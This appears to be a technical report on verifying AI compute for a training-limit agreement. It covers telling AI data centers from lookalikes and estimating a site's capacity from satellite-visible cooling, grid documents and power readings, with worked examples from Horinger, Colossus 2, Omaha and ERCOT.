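Cloud data centers resemble AI data centers more closely than cryptocurrency mines do. A cloud data center serves customers day and night and has the same kinds of chillers, generators and substations as an AI data center. The same company often owns both, as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei do.

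The main physical difference is how much power goes into each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A rack of ordinary servers draws roughly 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 AI chips, draws about 120. An AI building therefore needs much more cooling for its floor area, and often pipes liquid directly to the chips. The piping is indoors, but the equipment that releases the heat is usually outside.

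Epoch AI used cooling to distinguish between parts of Huawei's Horinger campus. The North zone lacks the cooling expected of AI work, so Epoch tracks AI capacity only in the West and South zones. An analyst who relied on the owner's name, or on the groundbreaking ceremony for all three zones, would have counted the whole campus as AI.

Epoch AI has stronger evidence for its view of the West and South zones than of the North zone. The evidence for the South zone includes both its cooling and a building under construction that can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. For the North zone, Epoch AI cites only the lack of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings show that a lack of visible cooling does not rule out AI. Huawei could also upgrade the North zone later, though new cooling equipment would probably show in satellite images.

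Xie and colleagues compiled a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers from public sources and looked for evidence of AI use at individual sites, such as AI hardware or a building designed for AI. Only 181 sites, fewer than 2%, met their standard. They classed sites without such evidence as unresolved rather than concluding that they had no AI chips, because public records rarely specify whether a data center mainly serves AI or something else, such as streaming or web hosting.

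They then trained a statistical model to find features that the confirmed sites had in common, including power capacity, power per rack and type of cooling. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, but Xie and colleagues had no confirmed non-AI sites. They used a method that compares known AI sites with an unlabeled mixture. The model yielded simple rules, each combining thresholds on several features, and the researchers judged a rule by its "enrichment":

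enrichment = (share of known AI sites among those the rule selects) / (share of known AI sites in the whole test sample)

If 2% of the sites in a sample are known AI sites, and a rule selects a group in which 10% are, the rule's enrichment is 5. Such a rule would help an analyst decide where to look next, but 90% of the sites it selected would still have no direct evidence of AI. To make the test harder, Xie and colleagues applied the rules to companies excluded from the model's training data. They describe the model as a way of screening for evidence and warn that the weights it assigns to doubtful sites are not fully calibrated probabilities.

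A foreign observer could not apply all of these rules, because some features, such as power per rack, come from public disclosures and are not visible from above. Size is easier to observe. Xie and colleagues project that by 2030 AI sites will make up 4% of the data centers in their inventory and 29% of the power capacity, so the average AI site would have about ten times the capacity of the average non-AI site. A very large new data center is therefore much more likely to be for AI than a typical one. This inference is partly circular, though, because the model classifies sites as AI partly by their size.

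### Unknown tenants

Even a perfect analysis of a site that holds AI chips may not reveal who its customers are or how much of the site each one uses. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Sometimes the operator is unknown too. Nobody has disclosed who operates Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, one of the four AI campuses that Xie and colleagues expect to be the largest by 2030.

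At Rockdale, the Bitcoin miner Riot owns the land and the grid connection. Riot did not name the AI lab that had leased 191 MW, but Bloomberg reported the same day that it was Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Without that report, an outsider would have known only that a leading AI company was moving in. In Michigan, the tenant rents chips to its own customers, and the building's owner may not know who those customers are, let alone what they compute.

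A training limit applies to a single run, and a site's capacity can overstate or understate the computing power available to that run. Several tenants may share the site, each with too few chips to exceed the limit in the time available. Or one tenant may combine chips at several sites with different owners. Satellite images would look the same in either case, so an analyst would need leases, company accounts or the owners' cooperation to tell them apart.

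### Scientific computing

Supercomputers are the hardest of the three to tell from AI data centers, because many use the same chips. Scientists use them mainly for simulations. To forecast the weather, for example, a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and repeatedly calculates how air, heat and moisture move between neighboring cells. Thousands of chips do this in parallel and exchange results at every step, so the machine needs the same fast connections and dense cooling as one built for AI training. Many scientists now also train AI models on supercomputers.

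Germany inaugurated JUPITER, a scientific supercomputer, at the Jülich research center in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100 generation, and it draws about 16 MW at full load. Researchers use it for climate and weather simulation, physics and training language models. At the 40% efficiency of a large training run, JUPITER could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If its managers gave 10% of a year's computing time to a single AI project, that project could use 30 times as much computation as a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows, while the machine spent the other 90% of its time on science.

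The best clues to a scientific computing center are its location and its publicity. Supercomputers usually belong to universities, weather services or national laboratories, and a public ranking called the TOP500 lists the fastest ones twice a year, often with their power consumption. The ranking is less useful in China, where centers have largely stopped submitting their leading machines. A site of several hundred megawatts is also unlikely to be a conventional supercomputer. El Capitan, an American machine with more than 44,000 AMD chips, draws about 30 MW, a small fraction of what the largest AI campuses use.

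These clues identify the institution but not its current work. A supercomputer may run a climate model in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon with no change visible from outside. The type of chip partly shows which kinds of work a center could be doing. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training works with 16 or 8 bits. Some recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's B300, are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic, so a center that bought mostly B300s is probably not planning much traditional simulation, though a center with GH200s could do both simulation and AI training.

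Some centers would be reluctant to open their records to show whether they are training AI. The United States uses the supercomputer El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it would have lawful reasons to refuse a foreign inspector, and its refusal would be poor evidence of prohibited training.

### How far images can separate them

Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that satellite images were unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They argue that AI chips have no distinctive appearance and that, although some of the newest need liquid cooling, others, including some H100s, can be air-cooled. They accept that the cooling equipment might still differ but expect that a state trying to deceive observers could hide the difference. The Federation of American Scientists is more optimistic about images in general but agrees that they don't show the chips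 inside. At best, images taken during construction may show the planned layout of the racks.

This judgment seems too pessimistic for large new campuses whose operators hide nothing. AI racks have become much denser since 2024, and at Horinger cooling alone was enough to distinguish two zones from a third. The judgment still holds for supercomputers, refitted buildings, and designs like Amazon's. Heavy cooling on a small footprint is good evidence of AI or a supercomputer, but a building with modest cooling may still contain AI chips.

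| Lookalike | Signs shared with an AI data center | Signs that differ | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Large substation, heat, tens or hundreds of megawatts | Sheds or containers with fans in the walls; few generators; pauses when electricity is expensive | Whether part of the site now hosts AI; mines with liquid cooling |
| Cloud data center | Same owners and similar buildings, chillers, generators and substations | Less cooling for the floor area; usually smaller | AI chips in buildings with little visible cooling; who the tenants are |
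| Scientific computing center | Often the same chips, with dense cooling and steady heat | University or laboratory site; public listing; tens of megawatts at most so far | How much of the computing time goes to AI training |

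## Estimating a site's computing capacity from cooling and heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much power they can use continuously. Epoch AI uses the equipment to estimate how many megawatts the computers could draw and, from that, how many chips the site could run. The estimates are usually good enough to show whether a site could exceed a training limit, but they can't show whether it has.

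### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. In an evaporative cooling tower, warm water trickles through a stream of air and some of it evaporates, carrying off heat. An air-cooled chiller is a large refrigeration unit, usually a long box with many small fans on top. An air-cooled condenser blows outside air over coils without evaporating water.

The analyst then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space of a unit. Epoch AI compared such measurements with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that they predict cooling capacity well. For an air-cooled chiller, its model needs only the number of fans. The next step is a short formula:

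IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. With an overhead of 1.1, for example, 110 MW of cooling would support 100 MW of IT power. The analyst multiplies IT power by the peak PUE, the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity, to get the power capacity of the whole site. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

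Companies more often publish an average PUE, which compares energy use over a period and tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. Mixing up these measures can make consistent figures seem to conflict. If one document gives a site's capacity as 100 MW and another as 140 MW, the first may cover only the computers and the second the whole site.

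Epoch AI illustrates the model with one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and from these figures the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

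144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, and the computers may use much less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the site's three finished buildings. Dividing 210.5 MW by 1.2, the highest overhead the model assumes for Google, gives 175 MW, more than twice the listed figure. Google may have installed spare towers so it can service one without a shutdown, or it may have left room for hotter chips. In either case, an analyst with only the image would have greatly overestimated the building's computing capacity.

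### How far off the estimates can be

The same cooling tower removes more heat under some operating conditions than under others. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere between half and twice the model's prediction. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

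The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy. Some of the comparison figures are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. Epoch AI also adjusted the model after seeing larger errors in the same comparisons, and a model usually fits the data used to adjust it better than it fits new cases. A further analysis by Epoch AI gives a more cautious figure, suggesting that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, for example, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

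The remaining fifth would matter for an agreement. Suppose an observer flagged every site whose estimated power was more than 1.4 times what its state had declared. If the model's errors were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, the observer would flag about one honest site in ten.

Some sites are harder to estimate than average. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's first Colossus data center, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, around a published figure of 300 MW. Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six sources on the total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They gave figures between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

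These error figures don't account for mistaking one type of cooling for another. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers with large fans for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Evaporating water removes far more heat than blowing air over coils, so the model assigns much more capacity to a large fan on a tower than to a similar fan on a dry unit.

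Epoch AI recognized that 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that doubled the true figure would have been harder to notice, because a building could plausibly use twice as much power as expected. The risk of missing such a mistake is presumably greatest in countries where analysts have seen few local designs and have no permits or company statements to check their estimates against.

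### From megawatts to chips

If the type of chip is known, the conversion from power to chips is simple:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same servers as the AI chips. The IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74, based on the specifications of an Nvidia system. At that factor, 100 MW of IT power would support about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the site's computing capacity, and dividing that by the speed of an H100 gives the capacity in H100-equivalents.

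Unless a company has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the site, when the building opened, and which chips the owner had recently acquired. For example, it assumes Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building operating by the second quarter of 2025. This inference strongly affects the capacity estimate, because chips differ widely in how much computing they do per megawatt. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three sites.

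| Site | Operating since | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Google Omaha, Building 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| Google Omaha, Building 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Huawei Horinger, three buildings | June 2025 to August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 to June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

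The three Omaha buildings have the same estimated power, but the newest has almost three times the computing capacity of the oldest. The efficiency gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is nearly as wide, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. An analyst who assumed that Horinger was as efficient as Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100e. If China had honestly declared 81,000, the analyst would think it had concealed more than half the site's capacity.

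Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling equipment that four buildings at Horinger could support a total of 286 MW of IT power. A building can have cooling for racks that are still empty, so the paper also multiplies capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider district, the Horinger New Area. The result is roughly 217 MW, of which the three operating buildings account for 170 MW. The adjustment is sensible, but this second step adds uncertainty because it applies a district average to a single company, whose buildings may be fuller or emptier.

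Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after their sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a fourfold range.

As a check, they compared the result with total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11% of them, which seems plausible for one of the largest AI data centers in China. The check would catch only a very large overestimate. If the site had 141,000 H100e, its share would be about 20%, which is also possible.

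### The dispute over Colossus 2

A satellite image published by Epoch AI suggested that Colossus 2, the second large data center in Memphis of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had not reached the 1 GW that Musk announced in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power even in winter, when cooling is easier.

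The gap was too wide for the model's errors to explain. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice the estimate, it would have been only 700 MW. The choice between IT power and whole-site power does not explain the gap either. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a record of the site by date, lists 239 MW of IT power on January 13, because some of the newest cooling equipment was still unfinished. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site would have had a capacity of about 335 MW.

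The company's own figures later supported the lower estimate. SpaceX's S-1, the filing American companies submit before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to cover only the AI servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other computing equipment, which gives the 239 MW in its record. A second cluster brought the site to 490 MW by April, and a further expansion brought it to 946 MW by June. Musk's claim was therefore about five months early. Epoch AI was also too optimistic when it forecast in November 2025 that the site's total power would pass 1 GW in February.

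Cooling mattered less to the June estimate than to the January dispute. The visible equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply about 900 MW. Epoch AI nevertheless lists 946 MW, the figure derived from the filing. The difference is well within the cooling model's usual error, but the June figure relies more on the company's disclosures than on satellite images.

Counting the equipment seems to be the most dependable part of the method. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September 8. Both put the chillers' capacity at about 200 MW.

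Too little cooling, as at Colossus 2 in January, is strong evidence that a site can't be using the power claimed for it. Ample cooling, as at Omaha, is much weaker evidence that a site is using that power, because the operator may have spare equipment or may not have installed all the chips yet.

### Signs that a site is running

Analysts judge whether a building is in use by looking for signs that its cooling is running. The most direct sign in an ordinary photograph is turning fans, which leave colored smears in some satellite images. However, the Federation of American Scientists notes that images don't show how fast the fans turn, so an analyst can't use them to tell whether a site is half or fully busy. Motionless fans don't prove that a building is idle, since it may need only some of its fans on a cold day.

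A visible plume of water vapor above a cooling tower also suggests that the tower is removing heat. Plumes appear only in suitable weather, and only at sites that cool by evaporating water. Colossus 2 has air-cooled chillers and condensers, so it would show no plume even at full load.

Parked cars are weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they show people are on site, but those people may be guards, technicians or builders. Little else about the outside of a data center changes once it is finished.

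Sometimes an analyst has no direct sign that a building is operating and has to rely on how long it has looked finished. Epoch AI estimated that Omaha's first building began operating in April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and its other infrastructure had looked complete for five. It estimated that the third building began operating at the end of June 2026 because little construction remained in mid-May. Such dates could easily be wrong by several months if chips arrived late.

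Thermal images, like SatVu's picture of the Rockdale mine, provide more direct evidence that equipment is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to determine when a data center is operating and what type of cooling it has, but a foreign observer would rarely be able to get drone images.

Even a sharp thermal image would be hard to convert into megawatts, because the camera measures surface temperature, which also depends on sunshine, wind and roof material. An evaporative tower can stay fairly cool while releasing much of its heat in water vapor.

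Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Huawei's Horinger campus by late August 2026, and updated its estimates as buildings showed signs of operation.

| Date | Evidence | Operating IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1; none above Building 4, where a crane remained | 42 MW | 19,000 |
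| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 approved as complete in September, plus three months to install servers | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 17, 2028 (forecast) | Building 6, under construction in August 2026 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

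In August 2026, Building 2 had all its cooling equipment and looked much like its neighbors, but it had shown no sign of operation. Epoch AI found a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion procedure around September 23, and assumed that Huawei would need until late December to install the servers. Counting every finished building as operating in August would have overstated the operating IT power by about a quarter.

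The table gives the date of the image or document that provided the evidence, so a building may have started earlier. Building 4, which has about 22,000 H100e, was apparently not in full operation on March 5 but was operating on May 12, 68 days later. If it had started the day after the March image, it could have performed about 10^26 operations by the May image, assuming it ran at 40% of its chips' peak 8-bit speed. A gap between two images can therefore be long enough for a very large training run.

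### Why capacity is not use

Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Horinger's three operating buildings at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. This figure is for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. At the usual assumption of 40% of the peak, the time needed to perform 10^26 operations would be:

10^26 / (0.4 × 1.6 × 10^20 per second) ≈ 1.56 million seconds ≈ 18 days

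If an agreement capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, Horinger could reach the cap in 18 days and serve users for the other 347 days of the year. It could also set aside 5% of its chips for the run all year and serve users with the rest. Either way, the fans would be running in every image, and the cooling equipment would look the same as it would without any training.

The uncertainty about Horinger's chips hardly affects this conclusion. Across the 90% interval that Cottier and Bye give for the site's capacity, the run would take 10 to 41 days. If the developer used 16-bit numbers, which typically halve a chip's speed, the central estimate would rise from 18 days to about 36. In any of these cases, the developer could repeat the run many times in a year.

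A site with fewer than about 4,000 H100e would be too small to perform 10^26 operations in a year under the same assumptions. Such a site might draw only about 4 MW, well below the size at which satellites reliably reveal a data center. Almost every AI site whose size an observer can estimate from its cooling is therefore large enough to break the limit. More precise estimates would help check whether a state had declared a site's size honestly, but they would do little to show whether a large site had hosted a prohibited run.

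The difference between capacity and use is even greater at the largest sites. By the same calculation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, and the programming software company Cursor all use the site. An analyst who multiplied the site's capacity by the length of a typical training run and attributed the result to one company could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

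In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. The company's figure of no more than 10^26 FLOP for most of that year's models includes the later stages of training, according to a post by its cofounder Sam McCandlish that backslashN cites. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish attributed many recent gains in capability to better algorithms rather than more computation. Developers usually keep such figures secret from competitors, so outsiders have rarely been able to check their estimates.

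Vladimir Nesov made one such estimate and explained his error in a comment under the post by backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he suggested that the company might have used half as many chips and a 16-bit format instead of an 8-bit one, which would halve each chip's speed. The run would then have used a quarter of the operations in the same time, or 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a cap of 10^26 instead of three times above it. A site's cooling doesn't show which number format a run uses or what share of the chips is assigned to it.

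Lower caps would make a site's capacity even less informative. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to IT之家. Horinger could perform that many operations in less than two days. Outsiders learn how a company divides its chips between training and other work mainly from the company itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish this division, and the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

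## Reading grid connections and power permits

A site's electricity supply limits what its computers can do, as its cooling does. A large data center needs a grid connection, its own power plant, or both, and the paperwork for these often begins years before there is anything to photograph. An analyst can use these documents to check an estimate based on cooling. But some of the figures in them are only the power a developer hopes to use, others are the most the equipment can carry, and very few are the power the site has consumed.

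### From the request to the meter

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size. Engineers study whether the grid can supply that much power. If it can, the utility or the developer builds a substation and sometimes a new transmission line. The grid operator then gives "approval to energize", which is permission to start drawing power, so meter readings are available only after this step.

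The substation and the line limit how much power the site can draw, because neither can carry much more than its rating for long. That limit is often far above what the site needs. Suppose a substation has three 100 MW transformers so that the site can keep running if one fails. The site's design load is then 200 MW, not 300, and if the developer has also built the substation for later phases, the first building may need only 70 MW. A line's rating can also be a poor guide to the power available. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, point out that what the grid can deliver at a given spot also depends on limits elsewhere in the network and on how nearby equipment behaves.

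In the United States, gas turbines at a data center need an air quality permit. Epoch AI finds that the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the name of the owner. But a permit shows only what is planned, and the number of turbines on the site can differ. Colossus in Memphis at one point had more than twice the permitted number of turbines, and later had fewer than permitted. Turbines may also replace a grid connection instead of adding to it, so an analyst who adds 200 MW of turbines to a 200 MW connection may count the same computers twice.

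Permits for backup generators give the number of generators and the size of each. Sixty 3 MW generators total 180 MW, which would suggest a site that needs slightly less than that if they cover the whole load with a few to spare. If they cover only half the load, as can happen at the largest AI sites, the site needs 360 MW. Counting batteries would overstate the power a site can draw all week, because a battery rated at 100 MW may run for only two hours before it needs recharging.

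| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Intention | The project may be speculative, or one of several requests for the same building |
| Approval to energize | Ceiling | The building may still be empty |
| Substation and transmission line | Ceiling | Spare transformers, later phases, other customers on the line |
| Gas turbine permit | Intention | The operator may install more or fewer, or use them instead of the grid |
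| Backup generator permit | Intention, and a rough guide to peak load | The generators may cover only part of the load |
| Batteries | Power available for a few hours | They store electricity but generate none |
| Hourly meter readings | Actual use | A factory may have the same load |

### Requests that never become data centers

In Texas, requests for grid power far exceed what has been built. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, tracks large customers from their first request until they draw power. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the figures for April 2026.

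| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

By August, the total had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The record demand on the Texas grid is 85.5 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).

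Until July 2026, a company could join ERCOT's queue just by filling out an information form. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that speculators did so to profit from the boom without doing the work of financing and building a data center. For many requests, ERCOT knows only the megawatts, the timing and a rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Some of these projects may still be serious, since details can also be missing because utilities have backlogs of studies. In March 2026, ERCOT was still processing 137 new requests for about 140 GW in total by 2036, an average of about 1 GW each.

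Duplicates inflate the total further. A developer that wants one data center may request connections in several places and build wherever it can get power first. It may make each request in good faith, but the total then includes the same building several times. ERCOT now requires developers to disclose substantially similar requests, which may eventually show how common duplicates are.

Most requests in the table are too recent to have succeeded, so it doesn't show that 98.7% of requests fail. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW the following November, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Measuring the failure rate would require counting how many of the requests due to start in a given year did. ERCOT considered applying a historical "realization rate" of this kind to its forecasts, but decided to recommend relying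 on projects that qualify for Batch Zero, its new joint study.

Analysts can also ignore the queue's total and look at the last steps before connection. ERCOT must include a large customer in a quarterly stability study five to eight months before the site first draws power. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), presented to ERCOT's board in June, describes one such study. It covered about 3.9 GW of large loads due to start in the fourth quarter, less than 1% of the queue's total.

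Even projects this far along can be late. On August 3, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, and ERCOT stopped approving those of 75 MW or more. According to ERCOT (2026), the pause affected 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines that had completed every other step and were planned to reach a combined 6.6 GW within five years. For the audit, ERCOT wants proof that developers control their land, and it may ask for construction contracts and purchase orders or inspect the site. Its report is due on December 10, 2026. Those contracts would be useful to a foreign analyst, who will probably see only ERCOT's summary.

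An observer who compared a state's declared sites with its connection requests could therefore find hundreds of gigawatts apparently missing from an honest declaration. A lawful data center can also exist without ever having requested a connection. ERCOT notes that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside the Texas connection process, though the state's utility commission may still require them to register. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) also reports a marked rise since late 2025 in new power plants located beside large customers, but most of those customers presumably still want a grid connection.

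### Connected sites that draw little power

A site approved to energize may use much less power than it is allowed. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) put the approved total at 9,042 MW in March 2026. The sites' individual peak loads in one month added up to 3,883 MW, or 43% of that total. (The slide dates the month to March 2025, apparently a slip for 2026.) In the April figures, 5.9 of 9.1 GW was in use, or 65%. This share seems to be higher mainly because ERCOT's queue figures count each site's highest load ever, so a cryptocurrency mine that has since cut back still counts in full.

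ERCOT doesn't explain why so much approved capacity is unused. Some buildings are probably unfinished or have empty racks, because operators install chips over many months. Some operators may also have requested more power than they need yet. An analyst who calculated the number of chips directly from the approved megawatts would overestimate it by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3.

### Six estimates for one building

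Epoch AI chose a figure of 147 MW per building for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from six estimates between 139 and 190 MW. Some estimates came from reported power capacity, and others from Epoch AI's models, which start from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Crusoe, the company developing the site, had published figures for both power and chips in its 2024 impact report. Satellite images also show the site's substations and gas turbines.

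Epoch AI considered its chosen figure the most trustworthy and consistent with the others, although it is well below the middle of the range, which is about 165 MW. Epoch AI generally trusts a calculation based on a known number of chips more than one based on cooling, though the number of chips is harder to find.

The correct figure is likely to be near the low end of the estimates, because the substation and the cooling each limit power use, and a building can't continuously use more than the lowest limit allows. But an analyst should not simply pick the smallest of the six estimates. Each contains some error, and the smallest is likely to be one that came out too low.

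Six estimates are also weaker evidence than they seem if several of them rely on the same company statement. Agreement between a cooling estimate and a utility document is more convincing than agreement between two news articles that quote one press release. The analyst should also check the dates before treating a disagreement as suspicious, because a permit may describe a plan that the developer has since changed, while a new image shows what is there now. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, construction of the second phase paused in January 2025, and an estimate based on the original plans would have counted that phase too early.

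The differences between the power estimates for Abilene would matter if a state had to declare its sites' power. If the United States had declared 147 MW per building, an observer who trusted the 190 MW estimate would have thought the declaration was 43 MW too low. The differences hardly matter for a training limit. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.4, as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Colossus 2, and the usual 40% efficiency, one building could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days at the highest power estimate and twelve and a half days at the lowest.

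### What hourly readings add

An hourly meter shows how much electricity a site has used and when. The total limits computation more tightly than capacity does, because capacity also counts time when chips are idle. At one kilowatt per H100 and 40% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 35 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or about 70 GWh with 16-bit numbers. An H100 site that used 20 GWh in a year could not have done the whole run in that time. A site drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, so the 8-bit run would account for only 4% of its electricity.

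The timing of power use can also help distinguish training from inference, and Mughees and colleagues describe the typical patterns. A large training run keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. Meta, for example, trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. On an hourly chart, such a run looks like a large, steady industrial load. Power use for live inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity, dropping at night when fewer people are asking questions.

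The difference is less clear in the most detailed profiles published in 2026. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power of H100 servers ten times a second on a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. They used the measurements to simulate a year at two data centers, minute by minute. One, with 10 MW of computing equipment, ran both training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). The other, with 1 MW, answered users' requests. The job timings came mainly from records of a Shanghai AI laboratory, and the request timings from Microsoft's cloud service.

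The table compares how much the two simulated loads varied. The ratio is the year's highest power divided by its average power, so a perfectly steady load would have a ratio of 1.

| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Training and inference had practically the same daily rhythm when at least 40% of the servers were in use. The rhythm was clear at 40% and 60% and faded at 80%. Inference picked up after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. Training jobs picked up after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m., since researchers submit more jobs during the working day.

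This does not contradict Mughees and colleagues, because the simulated training site ran thousands of small jobs a day, none of them on more than 64 AI chips. A run big enough to exceed a training limit of 10^26 FLOP would occupy far more chips for much longer, and its power draw should be steady from hour to hour. A strong daily rhythm is therefore good evidence that no single large run is using the whole site, but it doesn't rule out a run on part of it. If a site's load swings between 50 and 90 MW, the constant 50 MW could come from a training run, from serving users in other countries, or from idle servers.

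A steady load is weaker evidence of training, because several ordinary practices flatten inference:

- **Busy servers.** In the measurements by Vercellino and colleagues, a server's power leveled off at about 2.8 kW, out of a rated 3.5, at only 25 requests per second. If demand is above that level day and night, the power hardly changes.
- **Batch work.** Some requests can wait, such as summarizing a company's archive, so an operator can save them for the night. Vercellino and colleagues expect chips doing this kind of work to run close to their rated power.
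- **Users in several time zones.** Suppose 60% of a site's users live in one region and 40% in another, twelve hours away, and each group's demand swings smoothly by 50% above and below its average. The smaller group's peak fills most of the larger group's trough, and the combined demand swings by only 10% (0.6 × 50% − 0.4 × 50%).

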